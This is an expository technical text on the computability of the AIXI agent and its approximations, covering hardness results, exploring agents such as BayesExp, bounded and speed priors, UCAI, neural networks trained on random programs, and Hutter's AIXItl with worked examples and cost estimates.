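| Optimal agent in a computable environment that never ends | in Δ2; Σ1-hard for some environments | computable |
| Optimal agent in a lower semicomputable environment | in Δ3; Π2-hard for some environments | in Δ2; Σ1-hard for some environments |
| AIXI, for every universal machine | in Δ3; not computable | in Δ2; not computable |
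| AIXI, for specially chosen machines | Σ1-hard | Σ1-hard for ε = 1/9 |

The hardness results for exactly optimal policies in the first two rows assume that ties always go to a particular action. Leike calls the agents in these rows AIMU and AINU. The last row comes from the halting construction in the previous section.

Leike and Hutter's paper and its journal version, *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (2018), both state in their abstracts that AIXI is not limit computable. Leike and Hutter prove this for a specially chosen machine when the value counts only histories that never end. If the value counts all rewards, their lower bound for AIXI is only Σ1-hardness, which does not rule out a limit computable policy.

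### Computable policies with nearly the same score

No computable policy is ε-optimal after every history, but some do almost as well as AIXI when value is measured from the start. The intelligence measure mentioned earlier, proposed by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, scores a policy by its value under ξ before the first action. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, and Leike's thesis extends the result to policies that choose at random.

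The proof uses a lookup table. With a discount constant of 0.9, the effective horizon for ε = 0.01 is 44 steps, so a policy that stores AIXI's actions for those steps and then repeats one arbitrary action forever will score within 0.01 of AIXI. With two actions and two percepts, the table needs 2^44 − 1 entries of one bit each, about 2.2 terabytes.

This policy is computable because any finite table can be part of a program. But the proof doesn't show how to fill in the table, since the entries are AIXI's actions. Listing all possible tables and comparing their scores doesn't solve this, because a computer can approximate the scores only from below, without an error bound. For the specially chosen machine, a program that produced a good enough table for any given ε would solve the halting problem. If ε is much smaller than the probability of the observations that select program n, the table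 must contain the right action for those observations, and that action reveals whether program n halts.

*From AGI to ASI* describes the score as continuous and suggests that, given the right algorithms, it improves in principle with more compute and data. But for some universal machines, the scores have large gaps. Leike and Hutter describe a mixture that gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment where the first action determines whether the reward is 1 forever or 0 forever, so no deterministic policy scores between 0.001 and 0.999.

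A high score also means little without a good reason for choosing a particular machine. Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy, even one that always takes the same action, there is a universal machine on which its score is almost the highest possible. The machine's prior gives a large weight to an environment that behaves like ξ while the agent follows the policy, and gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. An AIXI agent that uses this prior has little reason to try anything else, and its score on another machine can be close to the minimum.

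### A limit computable agent that keeps exploring

Another standard is whether an agent eventually learns to act well in whatever environment it faces. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) distinguishes two versions. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class, the gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the average gap over all steps so far shrinks to zero. The weak version allows infinitely many serious mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

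Both versions compare the agent only with the best that any policy could still achieve from its current situation. An agent that falls into an inescapable trap counts as optimal from then on, because no other policy could do better there. Lattimore and Hutter consider this unavoidable when environments can contain such traps.

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. AIXI eventually stops exploring because it expects to lose more reward by exploring than it would gain. It may therefore never discover a better option that appears later.

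No computable deterministic policy meets the weak standard either. Lattimore and Hutter use an environment that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action differs from the one the policy would choose. The policy always earns 0 and the best possible value is 1, so the gap never shrinks. A deterministic policy that meets the standard can therefore be limit computable at best. Their proof does not rule out a computable policy that uses randomness.

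BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, adds exploration to AIXI. At each step k, it calculates how much information about the true environment the best exploratory plan is likely to provide. If this exceeds a threshold εₖ, the agent follows that plan for a whole effective horizon. Otherwise it takes one step as AIXI would. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes the result as bursts of exploration when the agent believes exploring is worthwhile. The threshold falls towards zero, so the agent never stops exploring permanently.

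*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) lists BayesExp among three notable agents that are asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Another, Inq, is strongly asymptotically optimal under geometric discounting. This is compatible with Lattimore and Hutter's proof that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal, because Inq explores at random. Leike and Hutter doubt that weak asymptotic optimality is a good standard, since BayesExp must sometimes take exploratory actions even when it has good reason to expect them to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

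BayesExp uses exactly optimal policies both to explore and to collect rewards, so ties are a problem again. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), Leike and Hutter do not expect BayesExp to be limit computable. They replace both policies with approximations. At step k, the reward-seeking policy may fall short of the optimal value by up to 2^(−k), and the exploring policy may fall short of the best expected information gain by up to εₖ/2. The resulting agent is limit computable and still weakly asymptotically optimal.

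The proof has to show that the share of time the agent spends exploring approaches zero. Each burst of exploration is expected to yield at least εₖ/2 of information, and the total amount to learn is limited, so the number of bursts up to step k is at most roughly a constant divided by εₖ. If Hₖ is the effective horizon for accuracy εₖ, the share of time spent exploring is at most roughly a constant times Hₖ/(k · εₖ). The theorem requires Hₖ/(k · εₖ) to approach zero. With a discount constant of 0.9 and εₖ = 1/√k, this ratio is about 0.066 at step one million and 0.009 at step 100 million.

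With γₖ = 1/k², no choice of thresholds meets this requirement, because the effective horizon grows in proportion to k. For the similar discount function γₖ = 1/(k(k + 1)), Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

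## Limiting the length and running time of environment programs

The universal mixture ξ sums over infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without printing another percept. Limiting program length to l leaves finitely many programs, and limiting running time to t ensures that we can stop running each one after a finite time. The mixture's probabilities then become computable, and so does the value of any computable policy up to a fixed depth.

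### The bounded mixture

Hutter defines the bounded mixture as

ξ^tl = Σ 2^(−ℓ(ν)) · ν, over all environment programs ν with length ℓ(ν) ≤ l that compute each probability within t steps

As l and t grow, ξ^tl approaches ξ. With finite bounds, ξ^tl keeps the main property of ξ, but only for environments within the bounds. For every such environment μ and every history, it assigns the percepts at least 2^(−ℓ(μ)) times the probability that μ assigns them. Solomonoff's bound on prediction errors follows from this inequality alone, so for binary percepts and an environment program of 20 bits, the expected squared errors add up to less than 7 over all time.

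Hutter gives minimising a function, predicting a sequence with a simple source, and classifying examples as problems that often fall within reasonable bounds. Strategic games are harder because the environment contains an opponent whose behaviour may take a long time to compute. The chemistry of biomolecules is also difficult.

The bounded mixture does not belong to the class that it mixes, because computing one of its predictions takes about 2^l · t steps, far more than t. Putnam's argument therefore yields a computable sequence that the mixture never learns. The program for this sequence has to store only l, t and a fixed piece of code, so for large l it is well within the length bound and falls outside the class only because it is too slow.

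### The cost of one action

Suppose the agent plans by expectimax to depth d, with |A| actions and |E| percepts. The plan has (|A| · |E|)^d complete branches. At each point in the plan, the agent needs the probability of the next percept under each of about 2^l programs, and each program may run for t steps. The cost per action is therefore

O(|A|^d · |E|^d · 2^l · t)

The agent must also keep each program's weight from one step to the next, because computing a single probability from scratch after k steps would take time on the order of |E| · k · 2^l · t.

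The following calculation shows the computation required with 2 actions, 4 percepts, a depth of 10, a length bound of 20 bits and a time bound of one million steps.

| Factor | Size |
|---|---|
| Branches of the plan, (2 · 4)^10 | 1.07 × 10^9 |
| Programs, 2^20 | 1.05 × 10^6 |
| Steps per program | 10^6 |
| Total steps for one action | 1.1 × 10^21 |

A computer that performs a billion steps per second would need about 36,000 years to choose this action. Each additional bit of program length doubles that time, and each additional step of planning multiplies it by eight.

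The guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because it covers only competitors that plan by the same brute force. Such a planner, if it knows the true environment, needs about |A|^d · |E|^d · t steps. The agent with the bounded mixture takes 2^l times as long and can compete with any such planner whose environment lies within the bounds. Hutter calls this class of competitors "completely uninteresting from a practical point of view". In chess, for example, it includes only players that examine every continuation, and these play very poorly in any reasonable time. If every position offers 30 moves, looking three moves ahead for each side means examining about 730 million continuations.

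Good chess programs skip unpromising continuations and reuse earlier calculations. The bounded mixture cannot represent such shortcuts because its programs describe environments, not ways of acting. Hutter's remedy, AIXItl, limits the length and running time of policies instead.

### Discounting slow programs

A fixed time bound t gives no weight to a program that needs t + 1 steps. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a graded alternative in 2002, the speed prior, which gives slower programs less weight without excluding them. Like Solomonoff's prior M, it applies to sequences without actions.

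Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analysed this prior and a variant of their own. Schmidhuber's version rests on an algorithm called FAST, which works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps, so that in phase 10 a 4-bit program gets 64 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. A program that prints the string x within phase i adds 2^(−i) · 2^(−|p|) to the prior of x. If t(p, x) is the time p takes to print x, the two priors are

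S_Fast(x) ≈ Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x)

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x)

where ≈ means equal up to a constant factor. S_Kt divides each program's weight in M by its running time. S_Fast also counts the length twice, which can reverse a comparison between two programs for the same string:

| Program | Weight in M | Weight in S_Kt | Weight in S_Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits, 2^20 steps | 2^(−10) | 2^(−30) | 2^(−40) |
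| 20 bits, 2^8 steps | 2^(−20) | 2^(−28) | 2^(−48) |

S_Kt gives the longer, faster program four times as much weight as the shorter one, but S_Fast gives the shorter one 256 times as much weight as the longer one, even though the shorter one takes a million steps.

Dividing by running time gives the error bound that M lacks. After k phases of FAST, the remaining phases can add at most 2^(−k) to S_Fast(x). Twenty phases take about 40 million steps and leave an error of less than one millionth. For S_Kt, the bound is 2/(k + 1), so the same accuracy takes about two million phases, and phase i takes i · 2^i steps.

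Prediction divides one probability by another, so the relative error in each must be small, not just the absolute error. The S_Fast prior of 100 coin flips may be as small as about 2^(−200), and the computation then needs some 200 phases to get the ratio right. A sequence that a short, fast program prints has a much higher prior and needs far fewer phases, so the computation times in the table depend strongly on the data. "Polynomial time" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length n.

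| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Time to approximate the prior of any string of length n | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Time along a sequence that some program prints in polynomial time | polynomial | exponential |
| Errors in the first n predictions of such a sequence | order log n | order log n |
| Extra loss on random data whose probabilities are computable in polynomial time | no useful bound known | at most order √(n log n) |

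The extra loss is measured against a predictor that knows the true probabilities. S_Fast lacks a useful bound here because it counts program length twice. On n coin flips, its guarantee allows a loss proportional to n, and any predictor could meet that guarantee. Filan and colleagues suspect that no good bound exists.

Neither prior is computable in polynomial time for all strings. If S_Kt were, Putnam's construction would give a sequence computable in polynomial time on which the predictor is wrong at every step, although it should make only about log n errors on such a sequence. Vovk's 1989 predictor does run in polynomial time, but its user has to choose the time limit in advance, and it may fail on sources that need more time. The speed priors don't require that choice, but they take longer to compute.

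### Programs that always finish

In *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, Katayama (2018) removes the bounds on length and running time and restricts the programming language instead. In some languages, such as typed lambda calculi, every valid program finishes. An environment program written in such a language always produces its next percept after finitely many steps, so the agent needs no timeout. Katayama calls the resulting agent UCAI, for Unlimited Computable AI.

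The class still contains infinitely many programs, but the agent can now bound the effect of those it has not run. If it has run all programs up to a certain length and the longer ones have a total weight of 2^(−30), the longer ones can change the numerator of an action's value by at most 2^(−30) times the largest possible total reward. No such bound exists for M. Katayama proves that UCAI's action values up to a finite horizon are computable to any precision.

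The proof represents each value as an endless stream of digits, and the program cannot change a digit after outputting it. With ordinary binary digits, a program adding 0.01010… and 0.00101… may never be able to output the first digits of the sum, because a carry from far to the right could still change them. Katayama therefore uses the digits −1, 0 and 1, so that a later −1 can correct an earlier digit that was too high.

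Exact ties between actions remain a problem, as they were for AIXI. UCAI breaks them by lowering each program's prior weight by a random fraction of at most 2^(−64). With probability 1, no two actions then have the same value, so the agent can always identify the better one in finite time. This may take very long, because separating two actions that would otherwise tie may require values accurate to more than 64 binary digits, and there are about 2 × 10^19 programs of 64 bits.

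UCAI saves some work by evaluating programs only when they can still affect the choice. If a deadline arrives before the choice is settled, it can pick at random among the actions whose values are equal in the digits computed so far. But it must still simulate environments many times for each action, and programs that always finish can take arbitrarily long. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) concludes that UCAI has the same problem with computation time as earlier approximations.

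Katayama presents UCAI as more powerful than AIXItl, but describes AIXItl as limiting environment programs. Hutter's AIXItl limits policies, so the comparison applies instead to the bounded mixture ξ^tl. UCAI is more powerful than that mixture because a terminating language can simulate any program with any fixed timeout. UCAI still does not cover every computable environment, because its predictions are computable and Putnam's argument applies to them too. Katayama considers this restriction acceptable because an environment can still simulate a Turing machine by performing one operation per interaction step, and expecting a whole computation to finish within a single step is unreasonable.

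### Training a network on random programs

Predicting with the bounded mixture requires running about 2^l programs, but sampling from it requires running only one. A computer feeds random bits to a universal machine and records the output, so each program is chosen with probability equal to its prior weight. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) used such samples to train neural networks to predict the next symbol.

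The training objective makes this equivalent to Bayesian prediction. For each symbol, the loss is −log q, where q is the probability the network gave to the symbol that came next. Suppose 1,000 sampled outputs begin with 0101, and 900 of them continue with 0. The average loss on these samples is lowest if the network predicts 0 with probability 0.9. The bounded mixture makes nearly the same prediction, because each program's share of the 1,000 samples is close to its posterior weight. The network never lists the programs or applies Bayes' rule. The search happens once, during training, and each prediction afterwards takes only one pass through the network's layers.

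Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the sampled frequencies converge to Solomonoff's prior as the number of samples and the bounds on program length, running time and output length grow without limit. A network also converges to the prior if it can represent it and training finds that representation. They call these two assumptions unrealistic, so the case for the method depends on experiments.

#### Data and networks

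The programs were written in BrainPhoque, a language with seven instructions that move a pointer along a memory tape, change or print the number under it, or loop. Since each instruction takes about 2.8 bits, the 20-bit bound from the earlier example would allow programs of only seven instructions. Each program ran for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed at most 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. To save time, the generator chose each instruction only when the program was about to execute it.

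Most random programs printed something dull, and only about 0.02% produced an irregular pattern. A second generator, which chose each instruction with probabilities that depended on the previous two instructions, raised the share of interesting outputs to 2.5%. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that such a change keeps the prior universal under mild conditions, but they had not yet retrained their networks on the improved data.

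The experiments compared five kinds of network (Transformers, LSTMs, plain recurrent networks, and recurrent networks with either a stack or a tape as added memory), each in three sizes. The largest Transformer had six layers and an embedding dimension of 256, which is far smaller than current language models. Each network trained for 500,000 rounds on batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences in all. The tests used 6,000 sequences from each of three sources.

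| Source | Yardstick | Result on sequences of 256 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Random sources in which the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits | exact Bayesian predictor | the largest Transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM came close |
| 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers | true answers | the largest Transformer was best by a clear margin |
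| Random BrainPhoque programs | loose upper bound on the loss of Solomonoff's predictor | all networks did better than the bound |

Networks generally improved with size. The first result is the strongest evidence that a network can learn to predict as a Bayesian mixture does, because an exact predictor exists for comparison. But that mixture covers only a narrow class of sources, and the networks in this test trained on data from the same class.

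For random programs, the networks cannot be compared exactly with Solomonoff's predictor. Grau-Moya and colleagues took each program that had produced a test sequence, removed redundant instructions, and used the remaining length as an upper bound on the predictor's loss. The true loss could be much lower, since shorter programs may print the same sequence and many programs together may give it a high probability. Beating the bound is still an achievement because the networks never see the program, but it does not show how close they are to Solomonoff's predictor.

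Networks trained on random programs also transferred some skill to other sources. Transformers gained a little accuracy on the algorithmic tasks, and LSTMs transferred best to the random sources in the first row.

The networks failed most clearly on longer sequences, and all of them did worse when tested on 1,024 symbols instead of 256. The Transformers deteriorated very quickly after symbol 256, and their errors were often ten times those of other networks. LSTMs performed best. An agent's history keeps growing, so it would soon be too long for a predictor that is reliable only up to its training length.

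#### What a low loss guarantees

A network can reach a low loss by exploiting statistical regularities without weighting programs by their length. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes this objection to treating good compression as evidence of Solomonoff induction. Any general predictor should exploit visible regularities, so good compression is necessary but is little evidence that a network weights programs by length. The objection applies to the results on random programs, where most outputs are regular and the standard of comparison is loose.

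Later work has developed the theory behind this kind of training. According to Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, the review *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) treats it as learning to compress data by approximating Bayesian prediction, and leaves open what happens when the training is imperfect. Li and Teng address that question. Let η be the network's extra expected loss compared with the exact mixture, in bits, summed over a whole sequence. They prove that in an environment with prior weight w, the network's expected squared errors add up to at most about

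1.1 · (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

The first term reflects the cost of learning which environment is the true one, and the exact mixture has it too. The second comes from imperfect training. For η = 0.01, it is negligible in common environments and enormous in rare ones:

| Prior weight w | log₂(1/w) | η/w |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(−5) | 5 | 0.3 |
| 2^(−10) | 10 | 10 |
| 2^(−20) | 20 | 10,486 |

Li and Teng show that, for the universal mixture, errors of this order can occur in infinitely many environments. Their construction starts with a sequence whose opening has probability 2^(−20) under the mixture. They then take a predictor that copies the mixture everywhere except on the next 10,485 binary symbols of this sequence, where it guesses blindly. This predictor loses at most 0.01 bits on average because the opening almost never occurs, but the opening always occurs in the environment that prints the sequence.

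Imperfect training adds little error on average if the test environments have the same distribution as the training environments. It increases the expected squared errors by at most 0.7 · η, or 0.007 in this example. A network can therefore do very well on a benchmark drawn from its training distribution and still fail badly in particular environments.

Adding training data from the environments that matter can reduce the risk. If a family of environments makes up a tenth of the training data, the second term for that family, averaged over its members, is of order η/0.1, or 0.1 in the example, however rare the family was before. But this requires knowing in advance which environments matter, which a universal prior was meant to make unnecessary.

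The choice of universal machine raises a similar difficulty. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that BrainPhoque gives no particular weight to problems that people care about. If translating programs between two machines takes up to 10 extra bits, Li and Teng's bound for a network trained on one machine and tested on the other contains η multiplied by 4^10, about a million. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes an ideal, incomputable learner that keeps a prior over many universal priors and learns which one suits its data. The paper also cites Sterkenburg's finding that no computable approximation of Solomonoff induction has any of its optimality properties. The guarantees for bounded classes still hold despite that finding, because they cover only environments within the class.

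### From prediction to action

All of this training approximates only prediction, so planning and policy evaluation remain to be solved. In the earlier example, a network would replace 2^20 programs of a million steps each with a single pass, removing a factor of about 10^12 from the computation. But the plan would still have 8^10 branches. If each pass took a millisecond and the planner needed one per branch, choosing one action would take about 12 days. Evaluating a fixed policy to the same depth takes less computation because there are only 4^10 percept sequences, about a million, but that number still grows exponentially with depth.

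The networks of Grau-Moya and colleagues also predict sequences without actions. For an agent, the random programs would have to read actions as well as print percepts, and training would require a method for choosing those actions. Random actions would cover short histories well, but a skilled policy soon reaches histories that random actions almost never produce.

Planning makes prediction errors in such rare histories more harmful. Suppose 1,000 plans each have a value of 0.5, and the network estimates 999 of them correctly but estimates the last at 0.9 because it predicts badly in an unfamiliar branch. The average error is 0.0004, but the agent chooses the overestimated plan because it has the highest estimate.

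## AIXItl: choosing among programs that prove a lower bound on their own value

AIXItl, the computable agent that Hutter constructed in 2000, runs programs that choose actions instead of programs that describe environments. Each program can plan by any method that fits within its time limit. AIXItl accepts only value estimates that provably never exceed the true value, which prevents a plan from winning because its value was overestimated.

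Hutter assumes that some program of reasonable length l, running for a reasonable number of steps t per action, behaves intelligently. He considers this assumption the basis of AI, though nobody knows which program behaves this way. Ideally, an agent would match every program with time limit t while taking only t steps per action, but Hutter suspects that no such agent exists. AIXItl instead takes about 2^l · t steps. In each cycle, it runs every admitted program within the limits l and t and takes the action of the best one. The best program is hard to recognise because no computer can calculate the value of its policy.

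### Programs that rate their own actions

AIXItl leaves the estimating to the programs. Along with each action, a program outputs a number vₖ, its claim about the reward it would earn from now on. After a history h, a program p outputs

p(h) = v₁a′₁ v₂a′₂ … vₖa′ₖ

where a′ₖ is the action it suggests at step k. Both the action and the claim have to be ready within t steps. Hutter calls p an extended chronological program. "Chronological" means that each output depends only on what came before it, and "extended" refers to the claims.

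The programs also work incrementally. Each keeps its results from earlier cycles, as a chess program might keep its analysis of positions, and spends its t computation steps in each cycle on what is new. Hutter thinks probably no AI system of practical interest works without storing results in this way.

The history h contains the actions AIXItl took. A program p needs these because AIXItl may have been following other programs. Suppose p would have gone left at step 3, but AIXItl went right and received a reward of 0. If p received only the percepts, it would wrongly attribute that reward to going left.

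AIXItl could instead admit only programs that would themselves have taken every action in the history. If program length were unlimited, this would exclude no useful behaviour, because for any program that disagrees with the past actions, another agrees with them and behaves identically from now on. But this other program may need to store the past actions. For 100 choices between two actions, that can take 100 extra bits, far too many if l is 20. Hutter therefore keeps all the programs as candidates, since one that disagreed with earlier actions may still be the best at a later step.

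### The condition VA(p)

A program that always claimed the highest possible value would win every cycle, however badly it acted. Hutter therefore requires each program to be a valid approximation, which means that it never overrates itself. In the notation used here, the condition is

VA(p): for every step k and every history h, if p(h) = v₁a′₁ … vₖa′ₖ, then vₖ ≤ ξ(h) · V_ξ^p(h)

V_ξ^p(h) is the value, under the universal mixture ξ, of following p's suggestions from h onwards. The factor ξ(h), the probability of the history, makes it possible to approach the right-hand side from below and, as explained earlier, does not change the ranking of policies. (Hutter's own formula adds up undiscounted rewards to a fixed horizon, but the condition works in the same way.)

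Claims on this scale can be very small. If ξ(h) is 1/1,000 and p's policy has a value of 0.8, then p may claim at most 0.0008. AIXItl chooses the program with the highest claim, even if all the claims are tiny.

Trial runs cannot replace a proof of VA(p). The condition covers infinitely many histories, and even for a single history, a computer can confirm a claim but not refute it, because its estimate of the right-hand side may always rise further. Testing may therefore never expose a claim that is too high.

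When all claims are valid, choosing the program with the highest claim never selects one that overstates the value of its policy. Suppose the highest claim is 0.0006 and ξ(h) is 1/1,000. The policy of the program with this claim then has a value of at least 0.6, though another program may have a better policy.

VA(p) allows a program to claim less than its true value, so a program that always claims 0 satisfies it whatever else the program does. Requiring exact claims would exclude almost every useful program, because a program generally cannot compute its own value under ξ. A program that underrates itself may lose to one with a worse policy, so a program with a good policy must also claim a high value to be chosen.

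A claim of 0 is always valid only because rewards cannot be negative. Katayama points out that AIXItl needs this restriction although AIXI does not, and says this is easy to fix. Shifting all rewards upwards fixes it but, as explained earlier, can change the ranking of policies in environments that may end.

### How close provable claims can come to the best value

Hutter argues that the provable claims can come as close as one likes to ξ(h) · V*(h), where V*(h) is the value of the best policy, because a computer can compute lower bounds that converge to this product. This matters because the rule would be of little use if the only provable claims were close to 0.

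Wyeth and Hutter outline a suitable procedure. It alternates between calculations for all the policies, each producing rising estimates of that policy's value, and records the highest estimate so far. After i steps, the recorded estimate is a lower bound on the value of the corresponding policy. Let program pᵢ run the procedure for i steps, then output this lower bound and the policy's first action as its proposed action.

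This gives a sequence of programs p₁, p₂, p₃, … whose claims approach the best possible value after every history. A proof of VA(pᵢ) only has to show that the procedure adds up rewards that environment programs produce and that later additions cannot lower the total, so it does not need to follow the calculation in detail.

The claim must be a lower bound on what pᵢ itself will earn. But pᵢ repeats its calculation at every step, so its present claim could be too high if it later dropped the plan behind that claim for a worse one. It can avoid this by keeping its old plan until it finds one with at least as high a lower bound.

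The number of steps needed for a good claim varies with the history, and no single pᵢ comes close to the best value after every history. Hutter considers this harmless because AIXItl can follow a different program in each cycle. He expects AIXItl to behave more and more like AIXI as the limits grow, which Leike disputes.

Leike writes VA(p) without the factor ξ(h), comparing vₖ directly with the value V. This difference matters because a computer cannot in general approach V from below, so provable lower bounds on V must fall short of it after some histories. Otherwise, a computer could approach V from below by listing all the proofs and recording the highest bound proved so far.

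### The algorithm

AIXItl has three settings: the length limit l, the time limit t and a limit l_P on the length of proofs. It also needs a formal logical system that can express VA(p). A proof in this system is a list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule of inference, so a computer can check it line by line.

Hutter gives the algorithm in nine steps, which the following list condenses. AIXItl carries out the first three once, before it takes any action:

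1. Write down every string of l_P bits and check whether it encodes a proof of VA(p) for some program p. Keep each program for which it finds a proof.
2. Discard all programs longer than l.
3. Add a timer to each remaining program. If the program has not produced a claim and an action within t steps of a cycle, the timer stops it, sets its claim to 0 and supplies an arbitrary action.

It then repeats these steps in every cycle:

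4. Give each program the latest action and percept, and let it continue its computation.
5. Find the program with the highest claim.
6. Take the action that this program suggests.
7. Receive the next percept and return to step 4.

No algorithm can decide whether VA(p) holds for an arbitrary program p. AIXItl therefore starts from proofs of VA(p) and reads off which program each one is about. It never considers a program that lacks a short enough proof, even if VA(p) holds.

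The timer is necessary because VA(p) restricts only the outputs a program produces. A program that runs forever and outputs nothing satisfies the condition trivially, and without the timer AIXItl would wait for it forever.

However, the proof of VA(p) applies to the program without a timer, so it does not guarantee the value of the program with one. Suppose a program outputs a high value based on a plan whose fifth action takes a billion steps to compute. If t is one million, the timer will stop the program before it finds that action. The value was a valid lower bound for the original program, but the program with a timer may earn much less. This cannot happen to a program that always finishes within t steps.

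### Three programs in one cycle

In this invented example, the agent can go left, go right or wait. So far it has only waited and has received a reward of 0 each time. Only three environment programs fit this history, and t is one million steps.

| Environment | Weight | Reward at each step | Time per percept |
|---|---|---|---|
| E₁ | 1/16 | 1 for going left or right, 0 for waiting | 2 million steps |
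| E₂ | 1/32 | 1 for going left, otherwise 0 | 100 steps |
| E₃ | 1/32 | always 0 | 100 steps |

The weights add up to ξ(h) = 1/8. Three programs seek control of the agent.

The cautious program always goes left. It bases its claim on simulations. It doesn't have time to compute even one percept of E₁, but it can simulate a long run of E₂, in which going left always earns 1, so it claims a value just under 1/32.

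The confident program always goes right. It never runs E₁, but it contains a formula for the rewards that E₁ produces, and its proof of VA(p) shows that the formula is correct. It quickly checks that the history fits the formula, then claims a value of 1/16. Hutter counts it as an advantage of proofs that they can establish high lower bounds without running the short, slow programs that contribute most to the value. The bounded mixture would leave out E₁ because E₁ exceeds the time limit.

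The boaster always waits and always claims 1.

| Program | Action | Claim | Highest valid claim, ξ(h) · V | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | left | just under 1/32 | 3/32 | 0.75 |
| Confident | right | 1/16 | 1/16 | 0.5 |
| Boaster | wait | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Step 1 excludes the boaster because its claim is false, and a formal system that proves only true statements contains no proof of VA(p) for it. If the boaster had been admitted, the agent would have waited forever, and the rewards of 0 would have fitted all three environments equally well.

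AIXItl compares the two remaining claims and goes right. Going left would have been better, but the cautious program could not justify a claim high enough to win. The agent still follows a policy with a value of at least 0.5, because the winning claim of 1/16 is half of ξ(h).

The next percept may change which program the agent follows. If the reward is 1, only E₁ still fits. The confident program again claims 1/16, while the cautious program cannot simulate E₁ and claims 0, so the agent keeps going right. If the reward is 0, E₁ no longer fits and the confident program claims 0. The cautious program still claims just under 1/32 because of E₂, so the agent switches to left. E₂ still fits only because the cautious program uses the agent's actual action, right, when checking it. If the program used the action it had suggested, left, the reward of 0 would rule out E₂ as well.

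### Checking each claim as it arises

A proof of VA(p) has to cover every possible history in advance. Hutter describes an alternative in which a program checks its claim in each cycle. It computes a claim by any method, then tries to verify that the claim is not too high for the current history. It outputs the claim if it succeeds, and 0 if it fails or runs out of time.

For example, a program might use a rule of thumb to guess that it can claim a value of 0.01 for its policy. It then simulates environment programs that fit the history and adds up their weighted rewards under that policy. If the total reaches 0.01 before time runs out, the program has confirmed its guess. The guess can come from a calculation that nobody understands, because a mistake in it can at worst lead to a claim of 0.

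Such programs do not need a separate version of AIXItl, because checking in each cycle is a special case of proving VA(p) in advance. Hutter notes that VA(p) is easy to prove for these programs, since one only has to examine the part that does the checking.

This works well when the check is a direct calculation. Hutter also allows a program to search for a proof of its current claim, but then the advance proof must show that whatever the program accepts as proved is true. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that all its theorems about such claims are true. The program would have to search for proofs in a weaker system or confirm the result by calculation.

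### The optimality theorem

Hutter proves that AIXItl is at least as good as any program within its limits, but "good" has a special meaning here. He calls a program p effectively more or equally intelligent than p′, written p ⪰ᶜ p′, if its claim is at least as high after every history:

p ⪰ᶜ p′ if and only if vₖ(h) ≥ v′ₖ(h) for every step k and every history h

This effective intelligence order compares programs by the values they output for themselves, which may differ from their true values. It replaces Hutter's earlier order, which used expected reward under ξ. The new order is still not decidable. A computer can show that p does not rank above p′ by finding a history in which p outputs a lower value than p′, but if no such history exists, the search may never end.

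The order is also partial, so some pairs of programs have no ranking. In the example, neither program ranks above the other, because the confident program claims more at first but the cautious one claims more if going right earns 0. AIXItl ranks above both because its claim, after any history, is the highest claim of the programs it runs.

The theorem generalises this. Let p be any extended chronological program that

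- is at most l bits long
- takes at most t steps per cycle
- has a proof of VA(p) no longer than l_P.

Then AIXItl ⪰ᶜ p, because the setup finds the proof of VA(p) and keeps p, the timer never stops p, and AIXItl picks the highest claim in each cycle, which is at least as high as p's.

The theorem is useful only because it requires claims to be valid. Otherwise, a program that always claimed the highest possible value would rank above every other program, whatever its actual value. A valid claim is a lower bound, so a program with a high claim must have a high value, but one with a low claim may have a high value too. For example, a program that plays perfect chess but always claims 0 ranks below a mediocre one with a provably valid small positive claim. The theorem therefore does not show that AIXItl earns as much reward as every program within the length and time limits.

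Hutter summarises the theorem by saying that AIXItl solves any AI problem that has a computable solution. This holds only in the sense of the order, and only for solutions whose high claims about their own value can be justified by short enough proofs.

The code for AIXItl is short, consisting of a fixed part and the three settings. Hutter gives its length as O(log(l · t · l_P)). For l = 20, t = one million and l_P = 100, the product is two billion, whose base-2 logarithm is about 31. The agent can outrank programs much longer than itself because it finds them by enumeration instead of storing them in its code.

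### The cost

The setup takes on the order of l_P² · 2^l_P steps, because there are 2^l_P strings and checking each one takes about l_P² steps. Each cycle takes on the order of 2^l · t steps. The table applies these formulas to the settings above for a computer that performs a billion steps per second.

| Stage | Order of cost | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, once | l_P² · 2^l_P | 1.3 × 10^34 | 4 × 10^17 years |
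| Each cycle | 2^l · t | 1.0 × 10^12 | 17 minutes |

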